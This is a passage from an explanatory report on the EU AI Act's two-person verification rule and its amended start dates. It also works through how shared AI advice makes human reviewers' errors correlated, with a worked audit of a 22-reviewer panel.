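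The two-person rule does not apply yet, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The law's text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changes nothing between Articles 11 and 17, so the rule itself is unchanged. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* gives 2 December 2027 as the latest starting date proposed for this class of system. The final law replaced the proposal's conditional dates with fixed ones, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so the rule should apply from that day. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

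The word "separately" clearly rules out two officers looking at the match together. It is less clear whether it rules out two officers in different rooms asking the same AI model for help. Both officers are already checking an AI's answer, so neither starts from a neutral position.

Suppose the software names the wrong person, and each officer working alone would wrongly confirm the match 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both confirm it 4% of the time. Now suppose both officers consult the same second AI tool, which repeats the software's mistake on 20% of wrong matches. If each officer adopts the tool's answer 60% of the time and otherwise judges alone, each still confirms a wrong match 20% of the time, but both confirm it nearly 10% of the time. Testing each officer separately would not reveal that more than twice as many wrong matches now pass the rule.

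An agency that wanted the officers' checks to be actually independent could forbid them to use the same tool. It could also show each officer the suspect's photograph among several similar faces, without saying which one the software picked, so that the officer has to find the match instead of just agreeing with it.

### Auditing a panel

The randomized trial on old cases proposed earlier would show an institution how much independence its own panel has lost. Suppose a city gives 22 reviewers the same 200 old bridge files. For each file, it randomly picks eleven reviewers to see the AI's advice, which is wrong on 30 of the files. If the reviewers behave as in the original voting example, the city would find roughly this:

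| | Unaided | Advised |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer is wrong | 30% | 21% |
| Two given reviewers are both wrong | 9% | 9% |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.28 |
| Majority of three is right | 78% | 84% |
| Majority of eleven is right | 92% | 86% |

The error correlation comes from the first two rows. If one reviewer is wrong with probability e and two are both wrong with probability j, it is

(j − e²) / (e(1 − e))

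For the advised reviewers, the correlation between two reviewers' errors is (0.09 − 0.21²)/(0.21 × 0.79), or about 0.28. Advice made each reviewer more accurate but also made their errors more alike. These effects offset each other, so an auditor who looked only at how often two reviewers fail together would see no change.

Whether advice helps also depends on the size of the panel. The same advice helps a panel of three but harms a panel of eleven, because a smaller panel gains less from independence. The city should therefore test panels of the size it uses.

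The harm comes from the 30 files on which the AI was wrong. On those, the unaided majority would be right about 28 times and the advised majority about twice. On the 170 files with correct advice, the unaided majority would be right about 157 times and the advised majority every time.

Real reviewers' errors would overlap even without AI, so the results in the left-hand column would be worse than shown here. Advice might then give better results, as help during the task did for the cancer readers in *Tool and Trainer?*.

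At 15 minutes per file, the audit would take each reviewer 50 hours. The city could cut that to 15 hours by using only the 30 files the AI gets wrong and 30 it gets right, then weighting the results by how common each kind is.

Old files are unlikely to reveal a slant that affects one question in a thousand. The city can still test how the panel would respond to such a slant by planting wrong advice in a few files, as Shaw and Nave did with ChatGPT, and telling the reviewers afterwards. If reviewers who are right 70% of the time on their own adopt more than about 29% of the planted answers, their majority will be wrong more often than right on those files.
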